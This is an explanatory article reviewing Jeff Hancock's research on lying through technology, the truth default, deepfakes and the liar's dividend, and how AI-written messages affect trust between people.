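# Jeff Hancock on generative AI, deepfakes and trust

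## Hancock's early research and the 2012 talk "The Future of Lying"

Jeff Hancock is a professor of communication at Stanford University who studies how people lie to and trust one another through technology. He first dealt with liars professionally in the mid-1990s, as a customs officer on the Canadian border, and finished a doctorate in psychology at Dalhousie University in 2002. He then taught at Cornell University, where he chaired the information science department, according to the biography published with his online lecture *The Future of Lying and Trust*. In 2015 he moved to Stanford, where he founded the Stanford Social Media Lab. Much of his public reputation rests on his claim that people are often more honest when typing than in person. By January 2026 he was warning that AI would probably make people less willing to believe things, at least in the short term.

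In this field, deception means an intentional attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. *Digital Deception*, a handbook chapter from Hancock's Cornell years, applies this definition to messages sent through technology. Honest mistakes do not count because they are unintentional, and irony does not count because the speaker expects the listener to see through it. Hancock also distinguishes lies about who is speaking (an email from an invented businessman) from lies told by someone whose identity is known (blaming the traffic after leaving the office late). His later views also concern generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a request, and deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images that show a person doing or saying something they did not. His early research involved neither, and he explicitly left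 edited images out of the chapter.

### The argument of the talk

Hancock gave his 18-minute talk, *The future of lying*, in Winnipeg in 2012, and TED includes it in a playlist called *The truth about lying*. He opened with three kinds of lie that he and his colleagues had been tracking.

The "butler" lie, such as "on my way" or "my battery was dead", keeps other people at a polite distance, as a butler once did. It works because the other person cannot see where the liar is or what the liar is doing, and Hancock thought it mostly protected the relationship. Hancock, Birnholtz and colleagues (2009) had 50 instant messaging users rate each message for honesty as they sent it. The users marked about a tenth of their messages as lies, and about a fifth of those were butler lies, or roughly one in fifty of all messages.

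A sock puppet is a false identity that someone uses to speak in their own favour. Hancock's example was the British novelist R.J. Ellory, who had praised his own book on Amazon under the name Nicodemus Jones. Walt Whitman did much the same before the internet, but Hancock was interested in the scale of the practice. He described the "Chinese Water Army", thousands of people whom companies and governments pay small sums to post reviews or propaganda. North Americans call this astroturfing.

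Hancock argued that a lot of communication through technology among friends, family, co-workers and loved ones is more honest than communication face to face. His claim did not cover anonymous sex chatrooms or email fraudsters posing as Nigerian princes.

Hancock argued that people lie for a reason, to protect themselves or to gain something for themselves or somebody else, and that being out of sight doesn't give them one. The prospect of meeting also limits the lie, because a man who adds four inches to his height in a dating profile will eventually have to meet his date in person. Hancock's biggest idea was that online communication leaves a record. People have been speaking for perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 years and writing for only about 5,000, so nearly everything anyone ever said vanished as it was spoken. An email, however, stays on both the sender's and the recipient's machines, which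 makes lying online riskier than it feels. He ended by asking the audience whether they wanted their next message to be part of their permanent record.

### Phone, email and face to face

The central evidence comes from a 2004 diary study, *Deception and Design*, in which Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie had 28 communication students record all their social interactions for seven days and every lie they told in them. The students logged 1,198 interactions and 310 lies, about 1.6 lies a day each. They lied in 37% of phone conversations, 27% of face-to-face ones, 21% of instant-messaging exchanges and 14% of emails.

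Two existing theories had predicted something else. Media richness theory holds that people pick channels with plenty of cues, such as tone and expression, for delicate tasks, so they should lie most in person. The social distance hypothesis starts from the discomfort of lying and predicts that people will hide behind the most remote channel, which would be email. Hancock and his co-authors proposed instead that three features matter:

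- whether the exchange happens in real time, since most lies are unplanned answers to awkward questions (do you like my shirt?);
- whether it leaves a record;
- whether the parties are in different places, so that "I'm working on the report" is safe to say.

The phone has every feature that favours lying: it is live, it usually leaves no record, and the other person is somewhere else. Email has only the last of these features. The order of the results fits this "feature-based model" but neither of the older theories.

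The study is small for the claims based on it. The students reported nine email lies in total. The 14% is an average of each student's own rate, and pooling all the emails gives about 6% or 9%, depending on which of two inconsistent counts in the paper is right. Students also recorded honest interactions only if they lasted ten minutes or more, but recorded every interaction that contained a lie, however short. That rule inflates the rates, probably by more for channels where people have many brief exchanges. The difference between instant messaging and face-to-face talk was not statistically significant, so the finding about lying "online" is really about email.

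The study also relied on people to report their own lies honestly. Hancock and colleagues replied that the same people kept the diary for all four channels, so under-reporting should affect each channel about equally. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, though not of the absolute numbers. People probably forget small lies from quick conversations more easily than lies they typed, which would make email look worse than it is. A diary also cannot detect a serious lie that a student deliberately conceals from the researchers.

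Studies using other methods have had mixed results. In *Deception in computer-mediated communication*, Hancock and Gonzales review a study by Monica Whitty and Siobhan Carville in which people given hypothetical situations said they would lie more by email than in person. In another study using hypothetical situations, business managers chose face-to-face conversation first for a lie and email last. Hancock gives more weight to diaries because they record behaviour. He has good evidence for this, since many of his own diarists guessed that they had lied most by email when their diaries showed the reverse.

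A second diary study from the same team ranked the channels in the same order but complicates the talk's claim about loved ones. Hancock and Gonzales report that lies to family and friends were mostly told through some technology, while lies to strangers and acquaintances were mostly told in person. This may partly reflect whom people phone. Hancock did not mention the result in the talk, even though the talk was about friends and family.

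### Dating profiles and résumés

Diary studies of lying depend on participants to report their own lies. Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008) avoided this problem in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, a study of online dating. They recruited 80 daters in New York, half of them women, through advertisements that did not mention deception. They measured each dater's height and weight, read the age off a driving licence, and compared the results with the dater's profile. They ignored height errors of up to half an inch and weight errors of up to five pounds.

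Even so, 81% of the daters had given false information about their weight, height or age. About 60% were wrong about weight, 48% about height and 19% about age. Most of the errors were small, with an average gap of about three quarters of an inch for height and nine pounds for weight. Men overstated their height by roughly half an inch on average, not the nine tenths that Hancock gave in the talk. He also told the audience that the daters "always lied by a little bit", but one profile was off by three inches and another by 35 pounds. The daters seem to have known their profiles were inaccurate, since those with less accurate profiles also rated their own accuracy lower, and the errors tended to be flattering.

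This supports the idea that people tell smaller lies when they expect to meet. It cannot show that people are more honest online than offline, because Toma and colleagues had no comparison group of people describing themselves in person. The sample also leans towards honest people. Of the 479 people who signed up, 251 received invitations and 84 came to the laboratory, and anyone with a fake profile had good reason not to come.

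Guillory and Hancock's résumé study, *The Effect of Linkedin on Deception in Resumes* (2012), does have a comparison group. The researchers asked 119 undergraduates to apply for a well-paid consulting job whose requirements they would struggle to meet, and offered $100 for the best-fitting application. They randomly assigned each student to write a traditional résumé, a private LinkedIn profile or a public one. Afterwards they revealed the study's real purpose and went through the résumés with the students, who pointed out their own lies.

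Hancock told his audience that the LinkedIn résumés were more honest about what matters to employers, such as responsibilities and skills. The paper's results support this only weakly. Students with public profiles told 3.02 lies on average and the others told 2.78, a difference easily explained by chance. Those with public profiles lied less about past responsibilities (0.39 lies per person against 0.64) and more about interests and hobbies (0.37 against 0.10). There was no significant difference in lies about abilities, the category that includes skills. The effect for responsibilities was small and reached significance only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone.

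This may be the most informative of the studies for the theory. Email differs from the phone in two ways, because it leaves a record and gives the writer time to think, and a diary study cannot separate the two. Guillory and Hancock varied only the format and who could see it. Every version left a written record, and making the profile public did not reduce lying overall but shifted it to claims that a former boss could not check. The American radio programme TED Radio Hour summarised Hancock's view as the idea that a permanent record of verifiable facts keeps people honest. Verifiability seems to matter more than the permanence of the record.

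Hancock also cited a study in which strangers judged people's personalities from their Facebook pages alone, and their judgments came close to those of four good friends. This is evidence that profiles resemble their owners, but it provides little information about how often people lie.

### Why people miss lies, and what software can find

People judging whether a statement is a lie are right about 54% of the time, a figure Hancock drew from some fifty years of experiments. Half the statements in these experiments are usually lies, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People do badly partly because almost everywhere they look at the eyes, which do not reliably give a liar away. They also start from a truth default, a tendency to believe what they are told until something gives them reason to doubt it.

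In the talk, Hancock said that there is no reliable cue to deception. In *Digital Deception*, he had written of a small set of reliable cues, including a higher pitch and fewer body movements. The two statements are compatible if the cues appear in averages over many liars but are too weak and irregular to identify any one of them. Hancock qualified his claim in roughly this way during the talk.

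The 54% figure supports his larger argument. People often worry about email because the reader cannot see the writer's face. If seeing the face barely helps readers detect lies, they lose little without it, and the chance that somebody will check later is what restrains a liar.

Researchers can also analyse records. Hancock's example was research on fake hotel reviews that he published with Myle Ott and colleagues in 2011. The team paid people to review hotels where they had never stayed, and trained software to tell those reviews from genuine ones. The paid reviewers told stories about whom they had travelled with and used "I" far more, as if to show they had been there. Real guests wrote about space, such as the size of the bathroom or the distance to the shops. When Hancock showed the audience one review of each kind, they split almost evenly over which was fake, as his audiences usually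 did. He said the software was much more accurate than people, though he gave no figure.

Hancock cautioned that each type of lie has its own pattern of language, and his own results support this. In an earlier instant-messaging experiment, which Hancock and Gonzales describe, liars used "I" less than truth-tellers did, the reverse of the pattern in the hotel reviews. A detector built for one kind of lie could easily fail on another. The hotel detector learned from reviews that people had made up, so it may not work on AI-written text, which people are also poor at recognising.

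### The diary study, repeated

David Markowitz, a former member of Hancock's laboratory, repeated the diary study on a larger scale in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Deception and Design* (2021). Hancock was not an author. This time 250 people kept the diary for seven days, and the channels included texting, social media and video chat.

*People most likely to lie on video chat than in person*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the figures by channel. It describes them as shares of all lies, but they add up to only 58%, so they are almost certainly rates of lying per interaction, like the 2004 figures.

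| Channel | Live | Leaves no record | Parties apart | Lying rate, 2004 | Lying rate, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video chat | yes | yes | yes | – | 12.3% |
| Phone | yes | yes | yes | 37% | 11.8% |
| Face to face | yes | yes | no | 27% | 9.6% |
| Instant messaging | nearly | no | yes | 21% | – |
| Email | no | no | yes | 14% | 7.8% |

Social media was at 8.6% and texting at 8.2%. Seventeen years after the 2004 study, people still lied most in live and unrecorded channels and least by email. Hancock and his co-authors had wondered in 2004 whether people would lie more by email as they grew used to it, because the heavier email users in their sample told more email lies.

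The gap between face-to-face talk and email shrank from the original 13 percentage points to less than two. In *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, published in The Conversation, Markowitz called the differences between channels small and said that a person's own tendency to lie matters more than the medium. He also offered a rival explanation for the differences, that people may keep email for colleagues and video chat for closer relationships, so the differences may partly reflect whom people are talking to.

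In 2004, Hancock and his co-authors expected video calls to reduce lying, because the camera shows where the speaker is, but video chat had the highest rate of all. Markowitz counts this in the model's favour, since video chat is live, usually unrecorded and conducted at a distance. However, the result is weak evidence for the model, which could have accommodated either outcome.

Early in the talk, Hancock said that we all lie once or twice a day. In the repeat, Markowitz's participants averaged 1.08 lies a day, though Scientific American notes that a few frequent liars pulled the average up. In a 2010 survey of 1,000 Americans by Kim Serota and colleagues, 59.9% said they had told no lies in the past 24 hours. Writing to people we know does not seem to make us more dishonest, so that part of Hancock's claim holds up well. His stronger claim, that it makes us more honest, rests on a difference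 of a point or two.

### The people the talk left out

Hancock openly excluded scammers and anonymous strangers, which was fair for a talk about friends and family. Ordinary users of anonymous spaces also appear to lie less than their reputation suggests. In one survey that Hancock and Gonzales cite, 73% of newsgroup users thought deception was very widespread there, while 29% admitted to it themselves. In another, the best predictor of lying online was lying face to face.

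Professional deceivers do not fill in surveys, however, and few of the restraints on a dater or a job applicant apply to them. They do not expect to meet their victims, and the record they leave leads to a false name. Hancock and his colleagues had tested how motivation affects lying by having people lie to a partner either in person or by typed message. To motivate half of the liars, they told them that successful liars tend to have better jobs, higher incomes and more luck in finding a mate. The extra motivation made liars easier to catch in person but harder to catch in text, and motivated liars who typed their messages fooled their partners more often than any other group.

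## The truth default and how deepfakes could weaken it

Liars often succeed because the people they lie to don't wonder whether the message is true. Timothy Levine, a communication professor at the University of Oklahoma, built his truth-default theory around this. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine explains that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be. They don't consider doubting one another until something makes them suspicious.

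Hancock has used "truth bias" to mean much the same thing as the truth default, but Levine separates the two. Truth bias is people's tendency to answer "true" more often than "lie" when researchers ask them to judge statements. Being asked ends the default, because it makes participants think about honesty. This limits most experiments on deepfakes, since researchers who ask whether a video is real cannot observe people who would never have questioned it.

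Truth bias is hard to remove. In his first deception experiment, published with Steve McCornack in 1990, Levine made some participants suspicious by warning them about possible lies. The warning reduced their truth bias but did not eliminate it. Levine at first attributed this to lazy thinking. He now considers the bias useful, because most people are honest most of the time and communication could not function unless people assumed others were honest.

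The truth default is therefore different from gullibility. A gullible person keeps believing after good reasons for doubt have appeared, while someone in the default state has not yet encountered any. The default also differs from trust in institutions, which is an opinion people can report in a survey. Someone may say that the media always lie and still believe the weather forecast without questioning it.

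### Why believing usually pays

In an interview with Kim Ode of the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, Hancock used a story about a lion to explain the advantage of believing others. Two people are standing in a field, and one says there is a lion behind the other. The listener would look foolish for believing a false warning, but would die if they disbelieved a true one.

In this story one mistake is far worse than the other, but believing is usually the better choice even when both are equally bad. Suppose someone receives 1,000 messages and 20 of them are false. Believing everything produces 20 errors, while judging each message at the 54% accuracy typical of lie-detection experiments produces about 460. If a share *p* of the messages is false and the judge is right with probability *a*, believing everything produces 1,000 × *p* errors and judging produces 1,000 × (1 − *a*). Believing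 everything therefore leads to fewer errors as long as *p* is below 1 − *a*, here 46%.

The 54% is an average. People correctly identify 61% of truths but only 48% of lies, according to ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016). At those rates the judge would reject about 382 of the 980 true messages and miss about 10 of the 20 false ones, making roughly 393 errors in total. The break-even point moves slightly, to 45%.

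If judging each message catches ten lies but wrongly rejects 382 truths, it is worthwhile only when believing a lie does about 40 times as much harm as doubting an honest message. A fake request from the boss to transfer money can easily do that much harm, because the company may lose thousands of pounds, while a doubtful employee loses only the time it takes to ring back. Ringing back is also much more accurate than judging how the message looks or sounds. So it makes sense to believe most messages and check the ones that ask for money.

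The share of fakes matters too. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Taken at face value, this is past the break-even point, though it is weak evidence about messages from friends and colleagues. Better fakes also make judging by eye less worthwhile. Once accuracy falls to 50%, it is no better than tossing a coin, and suspicion helps only if it leads the viewer to check elsewhere.

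### How Hancock's worry developed

The Ode interview took place during Donald Trump's presidency, probably early in his first term, since its most recent survey figure is from 2016. Ode asked Hancock about the future of lying, the subject of his 2012 talk, and he answered that the danger is "that we think everyone's lying all the time". He said Trump accused other people of lying far more often than earlier presidents had. Falling for a scam is harmful, Hancock said, but so is being paranoid and cynical, which damages relationships and makes people feel less connected to society.

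Hancock still thought that technology did not lead people to lie much more to those they know. He thought the problem was hostile governments and scammers, who used fake personas and bots to get false stories into circulation. He gave the example of hearing a story from Kim, whom he knows and trusts, after somebody has fooled her. Kim is being honest, so nothing about her would make him suspicious.

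Hancock began working on deepfakes soon afterwards. In 2018, a visit to the University of Washington, where researchers had made a video of Barack Obama lip-syncing to old audio of himself, inspired a special journal issue on the subject. Hancock edited it with Jeremy Bailenson, who studies virtual reality at Stanford. In their 2021 editorial, *The Social Impact of Deepfakes*, they found only a handful of social scientists who had looked at the technology's effects.

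They expected people to be about as bad at spotting deepfakes as at spotting other lies, since people detect lies with similar accuracy in text, audio and video. They thought a deepfake could still do more damage than a spoken lie, because people rely heavily on sight. In one standard experiment, people asked to respond to both sounds and images often miss the sound when the two occur at the same time. People also tend to trust audiovisual material more than words because it resembles the real world more closely.

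This led the editorial to what the philosopher Don Fallis calls the epistemic threat of deepfakes. Video carries a lot of information because people tend to believe what they see in it. Once they know that anyone can fake a video, they learn less from each one and may refuse to believe a genuine one, even if no fake has ever fooled anyone.

The rest of the editorial is more hopeful. People stop trusting by default when they come across inconsistent information, when a third party warns them, or when they learn about a new trick. Hancock and Bailenson pointed out that email spam is much less effective than it once was, partly because people know about it, and that consumers have learned to be on guard against advertising. They expected people to become similarly resilient to deepfakes, and the special issue covered a Korean media literacy programme that seemed to help. The spam comparison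 may be too optimistic, though, because software now filters out much of the spam before anybody has to judge it.

By 9 January 2026 Hancock was less confident that viewers could learn to spot fakes. NBC News interviewed him after AI-generated and altured images had spread online following the US operation in Venezuela and a fatal shooting by an immigration officer. In the extract in Slashdot's *AI Is Intensifying a 'Collapse' of Trust Online, Experts Say*, he predicted that worry about AI would probably undermine "our trust default", "at least in the short term", and that for a while people would not trust what they see in digital spaces. He thought it was becoming impossible, if it was not already, to detect a fake just by looking at it, and that advice such as counting the fingers would probably go away. In his view, manipulated media have the most effect during fast-moving news because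 they fill gaps in the available information.

Hancock did not say how long "a while" would be. In the same report, Renee Hobbs, a communication professor at the University of Rhode Island, feared that constant doubt would make people stop caring whether things are true. An article from the journalism institute Poynter (2026) places the danger later than Hancock does and argues that, in the longer term, a collapse of trust in real evidence will matter more than the fakes.

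### The argument step by step

Hancock has not set his argument out formally. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. People believe what others communicate until they have a reason not to. Hancock says this explicitly.
2. Suspicion takes people out of that state. The 2021 editorial says this too.
3. Worry about AI makes people suspicious of whole categories, such as any video online, and not just of particular items. Hancock says that the worry will undermine the default. That it works on whole categories is a reconstruction, although Fallis's argument needs the same assumption.
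4. People cannot separate genuine images and video from fakes by looking. Hancock thinks this is true now or soon will be.
5. People will therefore doubt genuine material as well. Hancock's remark about digital spaces implies this, and Fallis states it outright.

The argument depends most on the claim that worry about deepfakes leads to general suspicion. Someone can worry about deepfakes when an interviewer raises the subject, then scroll through fifty videos without thinking of it. Even people whom Levine had warned directly leaned towards belief.

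The truth default may also stay intact and lead people to accept what AI produces. Levine (2026) opens *Automated Trust* with students who used references invented by an AI system, and warns that people do not consider whether something is true unless something prompts them to. He calls fact-checking the gold standard, but people have to become suspicious before they check. On this view, too little suspicion is still a large part of the problem.

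### Whether people can tell, and whether they doubt what is real

The claim that people cannot spot deepfakes has good support. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded viewers' answers, brain activity and eye movements, and none of the three reliably distinguished real videos from fake ones. It also found that viewers did worst on deepfakes of people they recognised, with only 23% of their answers correct. A familiar face seems to have reassured them when it might have helped them notice that something was off. Farid now says that deepfakes are evading detection tools he built, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

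Some visible flaws remain. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) still treats them as the main sign of AI-generated video and lists unnatural movements, extra limbs and inconsistent lighting. In Levine's terms, a sixth finger is a trigger that makes viewers doubt one particular image. As such flaws become rarer, viewers lose these triggers and are left with only a general suspicion of images. That general suspicion is a better reason for Hancock's concern than the fakes' realism alone, because even perfect fakes would leave the truth default intact if nobody worried about them.

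The evidence that people then doubt genuine material is more mixed. Hancock and Bailenson describe the main early study, published by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in 2020, as finding that the deepfake rarely misled people completely but left them more uncertain, which reduced their trust in news. Hancock and Bailenson thought this confirmed the worst expectations. But the study measured people's reported trust in news in general, and someone who reports less trust may still believe the next genuine clip.

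Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, cite studies from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that awareness of misinformation can make accurate information seem less credible. Their own experiment hints at the same effect. They showed people genuine footage of a politician slurring a speech, and some participants then read an apology from the politician. Even with this admission, these participants were on average undecided about whether the video of one of the two politicians was manipulated, rating it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided". But the researchers had just given them a definition of deepfakes, which probably made them more suspicious.

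### The liar's dividend

If people doubt genuine recordings, a guilty person can benefit by dismissing real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2019. Politicians were already trying it without deepfakes. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

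In the largest test, *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Some responses suggested that nobody can know what is true any more. Others blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

Both kinds of response increased support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, and they worked better than silence or an apology. They mostly failed among people who had seen a video, although blaming opponents worked in one study. Trust in the media generally did not fall. A fact-check could remove the politician's gain in support.

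Grohmann and colleagues suspected that video had held up so well partly because many of the Americans already knew the clips. In early 2024 they ran their own experiment with 182 people, mostly students, recruited in German. The participants watched either a Texas Republican or a Connecticut Democrat slurring their words, and learned of a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

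| Politician | Response | Leadership ability | Video seems manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Republican | Deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Texas Republican | Apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Connecticut Democrat | Deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Connecticut Democrat | Apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The politician was rated clearly higher after the lie than after the apology. Grohmann and colleagues conclude that a liar's dividend exists for video as well, but their comparison favours the lie, because an apology confirms that the politician did something wrong and may have lowered the ratings by itself. Their experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. In the American video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence and had no apology group. The two results are compatible if falsely calling a video a deepfake is better for a politician than confessing but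 no better than saying nothing.

The German results also suggest that doubt about the video explained only a small part of the lie's effect. The lie raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points, and in the researchers' statistical model, only 0.20 of those points came from participants thinking the video was fake. Some people may simply prefer a politician who fights back. As in the American experiments, the lie did not significantly change trust in the media, although people who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less.

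Grohmann and colleagues also offer an explanation that complicates Hancock's prediction. They suggest that participants applied the truth default to the politician's statement and therefore doubted the video. If so, the liar's dividend can work because people believe the liar, even if their truth default has not weakened.

### False memories

Hancock and Bailenson raised a more lasting danger, that deepfakes could change what people remember. Their evidence came mostly from virtual reality, Bailenson's field, where researchers can build and animate a three-dimensional double of someone. People who watch their own double do something may later believe they did it themselves, and do so more often than people who watch someone else's double. The 2009 study that the editorial cites for this refers to children in its title, and the animations in this research were fairly cartoonish.

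That comparison shows the effect of seeing oneself, but not whether video plants more false memories than words do. Maryanne Garry and Kimberley Wade compared photographs with text in a 2005 study on the editorial's reference list, and found that the written narratives produced more false memories. Perhaps this is because readers have to imagine the scene themselves, which makes it feel more like their own memory. The result may not apply to deepfakes, which move and speak and are much richer than a doctored photograph. But it is a reason not to assume that a more realistic medium will plant more false memories.

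### What people say about trust and what they do

Survey answers seem to support the idea that people are becoming more suspicious. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share of respondents who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 31% in 2016, according to the Star Tribune interview. Deepfakes cannot explain that fall, because the research behind the Obama video came out in 2017.

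Hancock told Ode that people suspect social media of causing the decline in trust, but that it has the opposite effect. When she asked how, he gave reasons why people might lie less online, including the records he had stressed in his 2012 talk. Those reasons do not explain how social media would make anyone more trusting, and people can become more suspicious even if lying does not increase.

His other reply was that people act more trusting than they say they are. He said that people claim they can't trust anyone, yet they let strangers into their homes through Airbnb and into their cars through Uber. This is a fair warning against reading too much into surveys. But an Uber passenger can trust the arrangement while thinking poorly of people in general, because the company knows who the driver is, records the trip and collects ratings.

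The same caution applies to Hancock's own prediction. Vaccari and Chadwick, Schiff and colleagues, and Grohmann and colleagues all relied on participants' survey answers. A stronger test would measure whether people have become slower to act on genuine footage, for instance slower to leave home when a video shows a wildfire approaching.

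## AI-written messages, authenticity and trust between people

A deepfake usually misrepresents someone who had no part in making it, but people also willingly have AI write emails and profiles for them. Hancock, Naaman and Levy named this practice "AI-mediated communication" in their 2020 paper of the same name. They defined it as communication between people in which a computer system acts for one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve that person's goals.

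Gmail's suggested replies are a small example. The user sees a few short answers and picks one, edits it or ignores them all. A dating profile that AI writes from scratch to make its owner seem attractive is a much larger example. Both count because the message goes out in a person's name. A politician's bot that chats with voters would also meet the definition, but a conversation with Siri or Alexa does not, because a voice assistant doesn't represent anyone.

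Hancock and colleagues thought it absurd to require a notice on a message that software had only auto-corrected. They were less sure about software that makes the sender look good. They suggested that readers might stop treating style as information about the writer, or might keep holding the writer responsible, as they do for mistakes a spellchecker should have caught. In the worst case, false messages would become so easy to make and so hard to detect that people could trust only what they heard face to face. Eight years earlier, Hancock had told an audience in Winnipeg that much communication through technology was more honest than face-to-face conversation.

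### The 2023 interview

Stanford University published an interview with Hancock in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that the era of the Turing test was over. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. Hancock thought people could no longer tell, and he worried about mass manipulation.

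Hancock did not think using AI was dishonest in itself. He said you can be authentic if the machine is "helping you be you". He had asked a class to use ChatGPT to write their dating profiles, and to his surprise all the students called the results accurate, though they would have changed them a little. He thought this use of AI could help people who are anxious or bad at expressing themselves.

AI-written profiles make it harder for readers to judge what the owner is like. Someone who reads a funny, warm profile assumes its owner is funny and warm, but the humour and warmth came from a machine. The profile may be perfectly accurate and still be nearly useless as evidence. A man who writes his own good jokes shows that he is funny, but readers can't infer this from the jokes in his profile if ChatGPT writes good jokes for anybody.

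Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested something close to both halves of this argument in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues, then edited an AI version until it reflected their opinion. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. To the writers, then, AI often seemed to help them express themselves.

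But 10,017 readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, saw the writers of the AI versions as more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more extreme (by 4.5 points) and much better educated. Most writers did not want to look more extreme, yet they edited the AI paragraphs only 23% of the time. Warning a second group of writers about the problem made no reliable difference.

The differences between writers shrank too. AI raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for people whose own paragraphs sounded unsure, but by only 2.6 points for people who already sounded confident. This is good evidence for Hancock's point about lost signals. In a further test with 8,798 readers, however, people trusted AI-assisted writers more when the AI had distorted more. Readers didn't notice they were losing information, so the loss didn't make them suspicious.

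Hancock was less sure who, if anyone, is deceiving the reader when a machine writes something false. He said a chatbot can lie about what it is or describe experiences it never had. But most definitions of deception, including the one he had used at Cornell, require an intent to mislead. He said he didn't know whether responsibility goes back to the person giving the instructions.

Sending an AI-written message plausibly counts as deception when the sender knows that the text is false. The question is harder when the sender doesn't check the text, as when ChatGPT put invented references into a statement that Hancock later wrote for a court. Nobody meant to mislead the reader, so by his own definition this is misinformation but not deception.

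### Telling AI writing from human writing

Hancock's own evidence that people cannot recognise AI writing comes from profiles rather than conversations. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman ran six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants read real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru, mixed with profiles generated by GPT-2 or GPT-3, two earlier OpenAI models. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly 50–52% of the time. Neither a $3 bonus for good performance nor telling people the right answer after each profile improved their accuracy.

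Participants agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, apparently because they shared mistaken ideas about AI writing. The table shows how each feature changed the odds that participants suspected AI and the odds that AI had really written the profile.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that participants suspected AI | Odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% |
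| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |

Participants also took the word "I" and stories about family as signs of a human author, although neither distinguished human-written profiles from AI-written ones. In the hotel-review study, heavy use of "I" had been a sign that a review was fake. If participants had relied only on nonsense and repetition, their accuracy would have been 58.8%.

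The researchers then used software to pick out the AI profiles that people were most likely to think a human wrote. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written.

These findings concern models from before ChatGPT, and readers have since had a lot of practice. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine people to judge whether articles were written by AI. Half of the articles were, by newer models such as GPT-4o. The four people who did not use AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. The five who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same set and wrongly flagged only 3–4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of these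 five was wrong once.

The frequent users looked for formulaic structure and for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament". But the sample had only five of these users, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled one reader who had already done very well. One of the five also missed nearly all the text by o1-pro, the most advanced model in the study. An article also gives a reader far more evidence than a 60-word profile.

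Software may soon matter more than practised readers in detecting AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that leading AI models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it, and that they rarely mislabel human writing as AI-written. Their accuracy has a 0.94 correlation with their general ability. Hancock's claim still fits inexperienced readers without help, but a reader who wants to check now has a good chance of finding out whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

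### Suggested replies and suspicion

Hancock also worked on *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on how AI help affects a conversation. The researchers had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue in a messaging app and randomly decided who could use Google's suggested replies. Nobody could see which of their partner's messages were suggestions. The suggestions made up 14.3% of messages, and having them available led to 10.2% more messages a minute.

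Because the researchers randomly assigned who had the suggestions, they could separate the effects of using AI from the effects of seeming to use it. Partners felt closer to people who used more suggested replies and rated them as more cooperative, but they rated people who seemed to use more as less cooperative and more dominant. Participants were poor at guessing how much their partners used the suggestions, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use.

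The finding about suspicion is a correlation, and the causation could be reversed, since a person who finds their partner cold may conclude that AI is writing the messages. Even so, people who never used the AI's suggestions could be harmed by the suspicion that they did.

A second experiment, with 291 pairs, compared Google's suggestions with positive ones, negative ones and none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive ones did. Conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with no suggestions. Once the researchers removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, the differences in tone between the groups mostly disappeared.

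In the 2023 interview, Hancock said that suggested replies make people's emails shorter, simpler and more positive even if they never use one. He may have had other research in mind, but Hohenstein and colleagues found that tone changed because people used the suggestions, not because they saw them. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes a study by Hannah Mieczkowski and others with a similar result. People did write more positively in their own words when their partner used more of the suggestions, so the positive tone seems to spread through the messages people receive.

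### Admitting it or hiding it

Hancock said in the interview that being honest about using AI also has drawbacks. People find an apology less sincere when the writer admits that AI helped with it, and research from his laboratory found that they consider job applicants who admit to AI help less competent. Someone who keeps quiet avoids these judgments but may be inauthentic.

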